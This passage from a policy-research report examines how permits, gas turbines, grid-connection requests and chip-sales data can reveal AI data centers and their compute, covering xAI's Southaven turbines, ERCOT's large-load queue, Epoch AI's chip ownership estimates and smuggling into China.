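| October 31, 2025 | | 18 on site, at least 9 running |
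| December 11, 2025 | 18 operational, 27 on site by December 18 | |
| January 3, 2026 | | At least 27 on site |
| April 14, 2026 | | 33 on site |

The emails and the images show the same number of turbines through January. The emails also name the models, which matters because turbines differ in size. The 27 turbines could generate at least 495 megawatts, or about 18 each. Gaffney reports in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* that by July 2026 regulators counted 69 turbines and the plant's capacity was about 1,775 megawatts. The number of turbines had grown 2.6 times and the capacity 3.6 times, because the added turbines were larger, averaging about 30 megawatts. Counting turbines alone would have missed much of the growth in capacity.

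The capacity of on-site turbines can also provide a check on estimates of a data center's power. Epoch puts the IT power of the first group of chips at Colossus 2 at 239 megawatts, or about 335 megawatts for the whole facility using its usual multiplier of 1.4. The first 18 turbines could supply up to 400.5 megawatts, about a fifth more. That maximum is uncertain, because the ratings for each model in the NAACP complaint add up to only about 360 megawatts for the same 18 turbines.

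The regulator learned all this almost as it happened, but the emails appeared in the court record only in April 2026, six months after Colossus 2 began computing, by Epoch's estimate. A national government that wanted early warning would have needed to ask the state.

xAI also followed the ordinary permit process, but for different turbines. Its subsidiary MZX Tech applied in August 2025 to build a permanent plant. The state published a draft permit on January 16, 2026, and more than 200 residents came to a hearing in February, according to the NAACP (2026). In March the state permit board unanimously approved 41 permanent turbines, as told by Stribling, in *Mississippi regulators approve permit for xAI gas turbines in Southaven*.

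The pollution figures in such an application can also be used to estimate a plant's power output. The permanent turbines could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. A simple gas turbine releases very roughly 0.5 to 0.6 tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so 6 million tons would correspond to between 1,100 and 1,400 megawatts if the plant ran all year.

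### Regulators and courts

On January 15, 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated its long-standing policy that such turbines need permits. Nearly two weeks later, Floodlight used a thermal drone to record more than a dozen unpermitted turbines running at Southaven. According to ABC 17 News, Mississippi's regulator held that the federal rule did not change its exemption. In April, Senator Whitehouse wrote that the EPA had taken no action, according to the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities*.

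The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech that month, asking the court to stop the turbines until the companies have permits and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case. By then xAI had 57 turbines at Southaven, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The department argued that shutting off power to Colossus 2 would threaten national security, and a Pentagon official swore that Grok, xAI's model, was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work. The record of the lawsuit therefore links a gas plant to a data center and a particular model, which an air permit would not normally do.

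The court refused the Justice Department's request on October 19. The department had also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department could end the suit, Moltzen (2026) reported that month in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*. On October 30, Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources and that Mississippi's letter to xAI does not bind the court, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

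The October ruling did not decide whether xAI broke the law, and xAI has asked a federal appeals court for a pause, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026). After a hearing on November 9 and 10, the state board upheld the permit for the permanent plant's 41 turbines, according to Ireland's *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven* (2026).

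### Where the records fall short

A search for "xAI" in property records could have missed the Southaven plant, because MZX Tech, a Wyoming company with its main office in Texas, owns the land and the turbines. The NAACP connected the two companies partly through Brent Mayo, who was xAI's vice president of operations and was identified in correspondence about a stormwater permit as a responsible officer of MZX Tech. Confidentiality agreements can bar officials from naming the company behind a project, so even people nearby may not know who it is. Colossus 1 surprised some local leaders after what the Southern Environmental Law Center called a behind-closed-doors process. When a developer rents its computing, even a complete set of permits may name only the landlord.

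Local rules, and how officials interpret them, also affect what the public can see. Tennessee and Mississippi officials both let xAI run temporary turbines without permits, so the public lost the early warning that permit records usually provide. Elsewhere, a local government may require a permit but not post it online.

Plans also change after a company files them. Epoch AI counts permits among the most reliable sources on a site's future, but warns that projects shrink, grow and fall behind schedule. Microsoft paused the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025. At Southaven, the planned number of temporary turbines rose from 16 to 27 in four months, and the formal application described a different set of machines.

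Outside the United States, analysts may have little evidence besides images and company announcements. The Federation of American Scientists report compares the two for a 100-megawatt data center that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel frame did not seem close to complete until August. Khazna first promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

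## What do grid-connection requests show, and how often do they mislead?

A company that wants to run a large data center on grid power has to apply for a connection, often years before it needs the electricity. In Texas, some companies are already requesting power for 2033. These applications, called interconnection requests, could therefore give a government earlier warning than satellite images or most permits. But the public usually sees only totals without names, and companies request far more power than they will probably use.

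### From inquiry to energization

A company seeking a grid connection starts with an inquiry, telling the local utility where it wants power and how much. Engineers then study whether the grid can supply that power and which new lines or substations it would need. If the company goes ahead, it posts a deposit and signs an agreement to pay for the connection. The last step is energization, when the grid operator lets the site draw power.

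The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, publishes a total for each stage. It tracks "large loads", which are now electricity users of 75 megawatts or more. In its April report, ERCOT (2026) gave these figures:

| Stage | Meaning | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| No studies submitted | ERCOT knows about the request but has too little information to review it | 321 |
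| Under review | ERCOT is checking the studies | 93.7 |
| Requirements met | The request has passed the planning stage | 22 |
| Approved to energize | The site may draw power but isn't operating yet | 3.2 |
| Operating | ERCOT has observed the site drawing power | 5.9 |

Nearly three quarters of the 445.8 gigawatts had not passed the first stage. By June the total had risen to about 474 gigawatts, roughly 90% of it for data centers, according to *ERCOT Update* (Vegas, 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to the Texas Senate. The Office of the Texas Governor said that total was more than five times the highest demand ever recorded on the ERCOT grid.

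By June, ERCOT had approved only 8.9 gigawatts to energize, and those sites drew 4.0 gigawatts that month, less than 1% of the requested power (ERCOT, 2026). The 4.0 gigawatts is the sum of each site's highest demand during June, while the 5.9 gigawatts in the table uses each site's highest demand ever.

The 1% figure exaggerates how often projects fail, because most requests are too recent for their sites to have been built. Requests totaled 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 226 gigawatts in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. A fairer comparison starts with the 38 gigawatts that ERCOT was tracking in September 2022, according to *439 gigawatts are waiting. 3.9 are live* from lli-radar, a website that compiles ERCOT's slides. Even if all the capacity approved by June 2026 came from those early requests, ERCOT had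 approved only 23% of the 38 gigawatts in almost four years, and about 10% was in use. Some of the rest may still come online, since large sites grow in stages.

Requests near the end of the process are much better evidence. Before a large load can start drawing grid power, ERCOT has to include it in a quarterly study of whether the grid would stay stable. In August 2026, ERCOT (2026) expected the current study to cover six loads totaling about 1,959 megawatts, which would start drawing power in the first quarter of 2027. Another 17 loads, totaling about 6,874 megawatts, could qualify for the next study and start drawing power in the second quarter. That would give a government five to eight months' notice of a site's first grid power.

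### Why requests outnumber projects

Early requests require little commitment. To get in line in Texas, a company only had to fill out an information form, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*, and it could do so without a customer or the money to build. One company may also apply in several places and build only where it gets power first or on the best terms. If a company planning one 500-megawatt data center applies to three utilities, it adds 1,500 megawatts to the national total of requests. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* describes many requests as "phantom" loads from large cloud companies shopping for sites.

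The total can also jump when a utility submits many requests at once. It rose by 172 gigawatts in March 2026, by lli-radar's count. RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes the surge to a batch of requests from one utility, Oncor. Companies did not plan 172 gigawatts of data centers in a month, so the date a request enters the total is a poor guide to when the project began.

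Request totals can also affect official forecasts. In April, ERCOT published a preliminary forecast of about 368 gigawatts of demand by 2032, more than four times the 2026 peak, but acknowledged that actual growth would probably be lower. Its officials later warned the ERCOT board that the request total means much less than it seems to, according to New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW*.

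### What happens when a request costs more

The clearest test of this inflation comes from Ohio. The utility AEP Ohio had more than 30 gigawatts of data-center requests before state regulators approved a special tariff in July 2025. The tariff requires a new large data center to pay for at least 85% of the power it signs up for, even if it uses less. Afterward, about 13 gigawatts of requests remained. The drop shows that more than half the demand depended on companies being able to request power without committing to pay for it. It doesn't prove that the other 17 gigawatts were phantom loads, because some of the companies that left may have had real projects that no longer made financial sense.

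Texas is running a similar test. ERCOT used to study requests one at a time, but in 2026 it created "Batch Zero", a joint study that will give each project a yearly allocation of power for 2028 to 2032. To qualify, a request needed an existing study and a technical model of how the site would behave on the grid, both by July 10. In a preliminary count later that month:

- 274 gigawatts had no qualifying study.
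- 20 gigawatts had a study but no model.
- About 205 gigawatts, or 41% of the total, were eligible.

The excluded projects can try again in later batches, and some may still become data centers, so this result shows how early most requests are. Many projects that did submit a model were not well prepared either, as ERCOT found only about 18% of the first 290 models acceptable on first review.

The analytics firm Enverus had checked 197 Texas projects for 12 signs of readiness and estimated that 55 of them, totaling 21.7 gigawatts, would get into the batch. ERCOT's preliminary figure for total capacity was more than nine times as high and covered 326 projects. Enverus may have applied a stricter test, but it also tracked far fewer projects than ERCOT had on file.

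Batch Zero also requires some applicants to post financial security of $50,000 per megawatt, or $25 million for a 500-megawatt site. That could deter a speculator who only has an option on land. But Epoch AI puts the full cost of a data center at about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, so a 500-megawatt site would cost about $15 billion. A large cloud company could post security on several sites for a tiny fraction of what it plans to spend on one.

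Texas Senate Bill 6, passed in 2025, targets duplicate requests by making applicants disclose whether they have other interconnection requests in the state, according to Compute Law Blog's *Energy and water use reporting for AI data centers*. ERCOT asks about "substantially similar" requests. These disclosures should reveal when a company applies to two Texas utilities for the same project, but not when it applies in Texas and Ohio.

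### What a 500-megawatt request is worth

Suppose a company requests 500 megawatts for an AI data center. The request covers the whole facility, so the first step is to convert it to IT power with Epoch AI's usual multipliers, 1.4 and 1.2:

- 500 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 357 megawatts of IT power
- 500 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 417 megawatts of IT power

At 2,090 watts per Nvidia GB200 chip, as at Abilene, the site could hold about 171,000 to 199,000 chips, or 430,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents.

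The site would hold fewer H100-equivalents if it used older chips. An advanced chip of the H100's generation draws up to 700 watts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026). If other equipment adds the same proportion to the power draw as it does for the GB200, each H100 needs about 1,220 watts, and the lower IT power figure supports about 290,000 of them. A finished site would therefore hold roughly 290,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents.

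The next step is to allow for cancellations, but the public totals don't give a cancellation rate because new requests offset withdrawn ones. Cancellations in February and early March 2026 slightly reduced the Texas total, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Status Update* (2026), but by early April it had passed 410 gigawatts. Two of the figures above can serve as low and high success rates: 10%, the most that could have come into use from the 2022 requests, and 41%, the share eligible for Batch Zero.

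- Low: 290,000 × 0.10 ≈ 30,000 H100-equivalents
- High: 500,000 × 0.41 ≈ 200,000 H100-equivalents

These are averages for planning across many requests. A single project may open at full size or never open, so a government watching one site should treat the discount as reflecting the chance that the site gets built. The discount should shrink as the project advances. For a site that has signed construction contracts and is waiting only for permission to energize, 30,000 would be far too low.

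### Who is behind a request?

ERCOT's public totals don't identify the site or the customer, but its private files increasingly do. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect. ERCOT paused approvals for large data centers and cryptocurrency mines to start drawing power, including 17 large loads that had completed every other step. Utility Dive reported that these loads would grow over about five years to a peak of about 6.6 gigawatts.

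The audit covers about 300 projects, and ERCOT will disqualify any that don't respond or don't pass, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. The evidence that ERCOT may request depends on the type of project:

- A deed, lease or purchase option can show who controls the land.
- Company formation and ownership documents can connect a shell company to its parent.
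- Purchase orders and construction contracts can show whether work is likely to begin.
- A power contract, or a binding contract with the end customer, can show who will use the electricity.

ERCOT began sending out the questions in September, and its report is due on December 10, 2026. Its web page *Large Load Integration* lists sworn statements that applicants and utilities must submit. A national government with access to the files could learn the location, power and owner of many sites years before they open. It would be harder to tell who will use a site, because the electricity customer may be a compute provider. At a site arranged like Abilene, the files could list Oracle as the customer and not mention OpenAI.

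The public will probably learn much less. ERCOT is preparing a second report, on how data centers affect communities, and plans to identify unresponsive projects only in a confidential version.

The mid-Atlantic grid operator, PJM, provides even less detail about individual projects. A data center there applies to its local utility, which passes the expected demand to PJM for its forecast. PJM publishes expected growth by utility area, but no public list of customers at each stage. Company names become public mainly through regulatory cases. For example, Interconnection.fyi's *Colocation in ERCOT Evolves, Virginia Fast Track, and More* reports that Amazon filed a brief in a Virginia case about a fast-track queue for large loads. The brief shows Amazon's interest in getting power quickly, but not where any data center would be.

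The Midwest grid operator MISO has published announcements of new loads, many of them large data centers, and Epoch AI uses these announcements in its research. Federal filings can be more specific. Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid* reports that filings about sites in Wisconsin and Illinois named Microsoft and the data-center builder PowerHouse Hillwood. In both regions, an analyst has to search individual cases for company names, and a project that causes no dispute may never appear in a case.

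### Sites that make their own power

A site that generates all its own electricity doesn't need an interconnection request, so air permits or images are better evidence of it than grid records. Enverus identified 23 Texas projects that had bypassed the queue with on-site power. They total about 12 gigawatts, three times what all of ERCOT's approved large loads drew in June. The turbines at Colossus show how quickly a company can add on-site power.

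Data centers that generate their own power often still appear in grid records, but later. Epoch AI finds that nearly every data center eventually connects to the grid, even if it starts on its own generators. But the request may cover only part of the site's power. A 500-megawatt data center with 400 megawatts of turbines might request only 100 megawatts from the grid, and an analyst who estimated its chips from that request would miss four fifths of the computing.

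In Texas, if a data center wants to share a connection with a power plant that ERCOT had registered by September 1, 2025, the plant's operator has to notify ERCOT and get state approval. The rule protects the existing power supply, but the state learns less about companies that build their own plants, because data centers paired with newer plants avoid that review.

### Federal rules and official surveys

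Federal regulators are trying to make the connection process faster and more consistent. On June 18, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads, which it defined as users of more than 50 megawatts connecting at above 69 kilovolts, according to Wilson and Li's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026). The six include PJM and MISO but not ERCOT, which is outside this part of FERC's authority. The Department of Energy had asked FERC to consider a general rule, but FERC decided this would be too inefficient, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026). Utility Dive reports that FERC moved the deadline for the operators' replies to mid-November.

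FERC had already told PJM in December 2025 to write clear rules for large users near power plants, and it has since approved special processes for large loads at SPP, the grid operator for much of the central United States, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026). These rules cover how users connect to the grid, and faster connections would give a government less warning.

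Grid-connection requests don't show how much electricity data centers actually use, and the US government has struggled to find out. In an earlier pilot, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) approached 50 facilities and got responses from only nine data centers. Compute Law Blog reports that just one of the 20 private data centers took part. In March 2026, EIA launched three new voluntary pilots, seeking data on energy sources, electricity use and servers from 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC (EIA 2026). It planned to finish them by late September.

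EIA plans a second round of pilots in at least three more states, according to a letter from its administrator. In April, Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) published EIA's commitment to develop a mandatory survey, which first has to go through public notice and comment. The pilots ask for annual electricity use, which would help show how heavily a site is used but not when a training run started or ended.

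As of May 2026, no federal law required private data centers to report their energy use. One bill, the Clean Cloud Act, would cover sites above 100 kilowatts. Another would make companies disclose a planned site's location at least 180 days before taking any definitive step to develop it. Iowa makes data centers report their electricity purchases every year, but only to its revenue department. New Jersey's governor vetoed a reporting bill and recommended making the data anonymous, which would make it useless for identifying a particular site.

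Since 2024, the European Union has required operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report their capacity and energy use to a European database each year, although the public sees only combined figures. Germany has added its own requirements, according to devtake's *The US government is about to make data centers show their power*. European officials can therefore get IT power figures directly from operators, whereas Epoch has to estimate them from cooling equipment. The reports don't cover individual training runs.

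## How far can chips be followed from factory to owner?

Images, permits and grid requests are all tied to a place, so they are little help with a site that nobody has found. Analysts can also start from chip sales. If they can estimate how many AI chips exist and who bought them, they can compare the total with the chips at known sites to see how many are unaccounted for.

### Why analysts can count AI chips

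Only a few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that because there are so few factories, governments could track every new AI chip from the production line onward.

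Few companies design AI chips. Epoch AI counts chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and two Chinese companies, Huawei and Cambricon. It thinks all other designers together account for less than 10% of the world's AI computing power, although it has researched most of them only lightly. Meta, for example, has installed hundreds of thousands of its own chips, but most are probably older types with a small fraction of an H100's speed.

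### From revenue to chips

Nvidia seldom publishes the number of chips it sells, but it reports its revenue every quarter. Epoch takes the revenue from AI computing hardware, divides it among chip types using the company's remarks to investors, and then divides each part by an estimated price. For Nvidia's A100, the model before the H100, the calculation for the third quarter of 2022 was:

- $2.58 billion ÷ $12,000 ≈ 215,000 chips
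- 215,000 × 0.315 ≈ 68,000 H100-equivalents

The 90% interval in Epoch's data runs from 166,000 to 279,000 chips. Much of this uncertainty comes from prices, because buyers negotiate them privately and some pay for a bare chip while others pay for a complete server. Epoch assumes a GB200 sells for $33,000 to $42,000, and the same revenue implies 27% more chips at the lowest price than at the highest.

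Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given shipment figures that allow a rare check on Epoch's estimates. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If each Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, the model's total is nearly 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 7%, below Huang's. The Hopper figure is a weaker test than it looks, because Epoch had raised its price assumptions partly to bring its count closer to Huang's.

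Google's chips need an extra step. Google designs its TPUs but buys them from Broadcom, a chip company that completes the design and places the orders with TSMC. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip revenue in its 2025 fiscal year, and Epoch attributes $12 billion to $13 billion of it to Google. To find the price of a TPU, Epoch adds up the cost of the processor, memory, packaging and other parts, and then allows for Broadcom's profit:

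- Price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

A seventh-generation TPU costs around $5,000 to make. Google would pay its supplier $10,000 per chip at a 50% margin, or about $14,300 at 65%. Epoch considers both margins plausible, and the choice between them can change the estimated number of chips by more than 40%.

The mix of chip generations matters as much as the price. In January 2026, on expert advice, Epoch AI revised its assumptions about margins and how quickly Google moves from one TPU generation to the next. The revision raised its estimate of the number of TPUs by only 5%, but its estimate of their computing capacity by 36%, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data.

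Epoch's largest published error was for Amazon. It had estimated that Amazon had about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, extrapolating from two large data centers it had studied in satellite images. In February 2026 Amazon put the number at just over 1.4 million, and Epoch cut its estimate by 44%. Evidence from the factory had been much closer. A year earlier, Morgan Stanley had used TSMC's packaging allocations to forecast 1.1 million Trainium2 chips for 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 2024 production at about a quarter of that, which brings the total for the two years to nearly 1.4 million. Epoch cites both figures in its account of its methods.

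### From chips to owners

The largest buyers are the "hyperscalers" (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle), which have the biggest data center businesses. Epoch assigns every Trainium chip to Amazon and every TPU sold through 2025 to Google. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because many go first to companies that build servers.

Nvidia has repeatedly told investors that hyperscalers or large cloud companies account for about half of its data center revenue, but it doesn't give each company's share. Epoch starts with financial analysts' estimates of those shares and checks them against each company's capital spending. Analysts had put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. Using the same share for 2025 would have meant that Nvidia received a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending during an AI building boom, so Epoch raised it to about 13%. Its other estimates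 for 2025 are 21% for Microsoft, 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% for Oracle. Epoch also adds 3% to 6% to the hyperscalers' chip counts because they pay less per chip than smaller customers.

Estimates for CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in AI, are more precise because it publishes much more. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity, or 1,472 watts per chip. Nearly all the chips were H100s or the similar H200s, so an H100 needs more IT power than the 1,220 watts scaled from the GB200 above. For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only megawatts, and Epoch inferred which chips it had added from what Nvidia was selling at the time. Epoch estimates that CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of only 3% either way. At typical rental prices, such a fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close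 to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported.

Ownership of AI chips is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, according to Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

The company that owns a chip may not be the one using it. When OpenAI rents chips from Oracle, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts them as Oracle's. Computing can also be rented through several layers of companies. Microsoft, for example, rents some from smaller cloud companies and rents it out again.

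Sales figures also don't show where chips are, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* says the ownership data doesn't cover which country they are in. Epoch estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents in the first three quarters of 2025, and that about 250,000 were at Abilene by September. The sales figures don't show where the other half went. Some may not have reached any data center by then, because Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, which may be a server maker, and installation can take weeks or months after that.

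### The untraced remainder

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch's data to compile a ledger of the world's AI chips. They count 20.2 million "chips", but their figures match Epoch's totals in H100-equivalents, so the number of physical chips is different.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | What analysts know |
|---|---|---|
| Named companies | 15.7 million | Which company owns them |
| China | 1.12 million | Chinese companies bought them through official channels |
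| Other | 3.36 million | A mixture of known smaller companies and unknown owners |

The first row is almost exactly the sum of Epoch's estimates for the five hyperscalers (14.3 million), CoreWeave (0.85 million, including chips awaiting installation) and xAI (0.55 million). The other 4.5 million therefore lack a named owner mostly because Epoch hasn't broken them down by company.

Many of the owners in the last row are publicly known, including dozens of smaller AI cloud companies, such as Nebius and Lambda, as well as national laboratories and businesses that buy their own servers. Tesla has reported 120,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia got 15% of its data center revenue in 2025 from what it calls "sovereign AI", projects promoted by governments outside the United States. That revenue came mainly from Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain.

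Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is useful as an order of magnitude, but it is a judgment about how much further tracing would achieve, and the data behind it contain errors of about the same size. The model's shortfall against Huang's figures was nearly 0.9 million. According to the *Changelog* (2026) for Epoch AI's ownership data, Epoch also found in April 2026 that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other". This mistake had inflated that category by around a million chips, which had appeared to be missing.

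Most of the unattributed chips are probably spread across many ordinary data centers, and they are also not evidence that a hidden cluster exists. A million H100-equivalents in one place would make a site the size of Abilene, with cooling equipment that would be hard to hide. However, a well-known company could put some of its chips in an undisclosed building, and the ledger would still list them as traced.

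Smaller clusters are a more realistic concern. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Even 100,000 is only 0.5% of the ledger, far less than the error in the total. But a site that size, running at a third of peak speed, could perform 10^26 FLOP in about two and a half weeks.

### The count in late 2026

The ledger describes the market at the end of 2025, and the market has grown a lot since then. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The computing capacity of those shipments rose even more, doubling to 2 million H100-equivalents, because the newer chips are faster. That is equal to a tenth of the capacity in the whole ledger.

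Epoch also finds that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, it would rise from 20.2 million H100-equivalents to more than 50 million by the end of 2026. If the share without a named owner stayed the same, the capacity without one would grow from 4.5 million H100-equivalents to nearly 12 million.

It has also become harder to infer a chip's owner from its type. Through 2025, a TPU almost certainly belonged to Google. Broadcom now also ships TPUs for Anthropic, along with custom chips for OpenAI and Meta, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Anthropic's orders came to $21 billion by early 2026. Epoch calculates that Broadcom's target of 1 gigawatt for Anthropic in 2026 would take about 600,000 seventh-generation TPUs, or 10% to 20% of the year's production. Crediting every TPU to Google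 would now hide the change that matters most to a government, which is a frontier developer acquiring its own chips.

### How much of the total have trackers found?

Chip sales give Epoch a way to measure how complete its database of data centers is:

- Coverage = computing capacity at the sites in the database ÷ all AI computing capacity in operation

The lower number comes from chip sales, since nobody has a list of every site.

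| Date | Coverage | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 15% | 13 |
| September 2026 | 44% | 86 |
| December 3, 2026 | 46% | Nearly 100 |

TechSpot reported the November 2025 figure as the share still hidden. That appears to be a misreading, because Koopmanschap and Barten give 15% as the share Epoch had located.

If world computing capacity grew 2.6-fold while the share covered by Epoch's database tripled, the computing at sites in the database rose about eightfold. Coverage has risen only two percentage points since September, probably because Epoch is now adding smaller sites and world capacity keeps growing.

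The interval around the December figure, 30% to 79%, is wide because the figure divides one estimate by another. An error in the estimated power of a large site changes the numerator, and an error in chip prices changes the denominator. The delay between sale and installation also affects the figure. When capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, it grows about 27% in three months, so counting only the chips sold up to three months ago gives a coverage figure about 27% higher than counting every chip sold to date.

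The two numbers also rest partly on the same evidence. Epoch takes the chip types at sites such as Omaha from its ownership data, and it bases its ownership estimate for xAI on the two Memphis sites. If Epoch assumed that Google's chips were faster than they are, it would overstate the computing power of both Google's sites and the world total, and the coverage figure might hardly change. Coverage is therefore a fair guide to how much remains to be found, but it can't confirm the site or sales estimates.

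### China

The uncertainties are greatest for China, because some chips arrive illegally, some Chinese designers publish little, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Epoch estimated that China had just over 5% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, but it counted only Chinese chips and official purchases of foreign ones. ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, gives a broader estimate in its article *How Much Compute Does China Have?*

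| Source of computing | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million |

That total is about 14% of the world's AI computing, or 9% without the rented chips. A companion article on ChinaTalk instead estimated how much computing China would need to train and run its models, and also reached about 2.8 million. The two authors compared results only after finishing, so the agreement is encouraging, although both allow for large errors.

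Legal imports are the easiest to count, because the sellers are public companies and Nvidia designed special models for China to comply with US export controls. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of the most common model, the H20, equal to only 224,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk notes that the H20 has so much memory bandwidth that it may be better than an H100 for inference, so H100-equivalents understate its value.

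For Chinese-made chips, the quality of the evidence depends on the company. Cambricon, a publicly traded company, reported selling 117,436 chips of all kinds in 2025. Epoch used Cambricon's revenue figures to estimate that about 7,200 of these were small chips for other devices, which leaves about 110,000 AI chips. Huawei is much larger but discloses far less. The US Commerce Department estimated that Huawei made 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis estimated about 805,000. Epoch uses a figure close to SemiAnalysis's, partly because that estimate is much more detailed, and suspects that the Commerce Department's figure excludes chips made with imported parts.

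A speech on a Chinese government website, cited in a reader's comment on the ChinaTalk article, put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. If it refers to 8-bit arithmetic, which an H100 runs twice as fast, it equals only about 800,000.

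### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Most of these chips probably appear in the sales data as purchases by smaller companies elsewhere in Asia. Counting the smuggled chips under China would therefore shrink the ledger's "Other" row by about a fifth without changing the world total.

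Epoch combined two estimates. The first starts with chips that allegedly left legitimate supply chains and has a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's gray market by the volume each handles, which gives about 700,000.

Two cases account for nearly 90% of the computing in the list of alleged diversions:

- US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that diverted most of them to China. The indictment explicitly puts only $510 million worth in China.
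- Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to Bloomberg reporting that Epoch cites. Nvidia found equipment equal to about 86,000 chips at its sites, leaving 50,000 unaccounted for.

As the Megaspeed case shows, import figures can reveal how many chips entered a country, and someone can then count how many are still there. But a shortfall doesn't show where the missing chips went. Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China, and Epoch stresses that most of the allegations it lists remain unproven in court.

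Epoch then has to guess how much smuggling nobody has noticed. Its median guess is that journalists and investigators have detected 25% of the diverted computing, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its range is 10% to 80%, and the same list of cases implies eight times as much smuggling if the detection rate is 10% as it does if the rate is 80%. A single case can also shift the result. When the Supermicro charges became public, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents.

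The published estimates rely partly on the same work. In 2025 researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought about 140,000 chips into China the year before, and that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired that year (CNAS, 2025). ChinaTalk's estimate and the gray-market half of Epoch's both build on that work. Epoch's total is 47% higher than ChinaTalk's in H100-equivalents but only 23% higher in number of chips, which means much of the disagreement is about how many were the newer, faster Blackwells.

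### Chips that China rents

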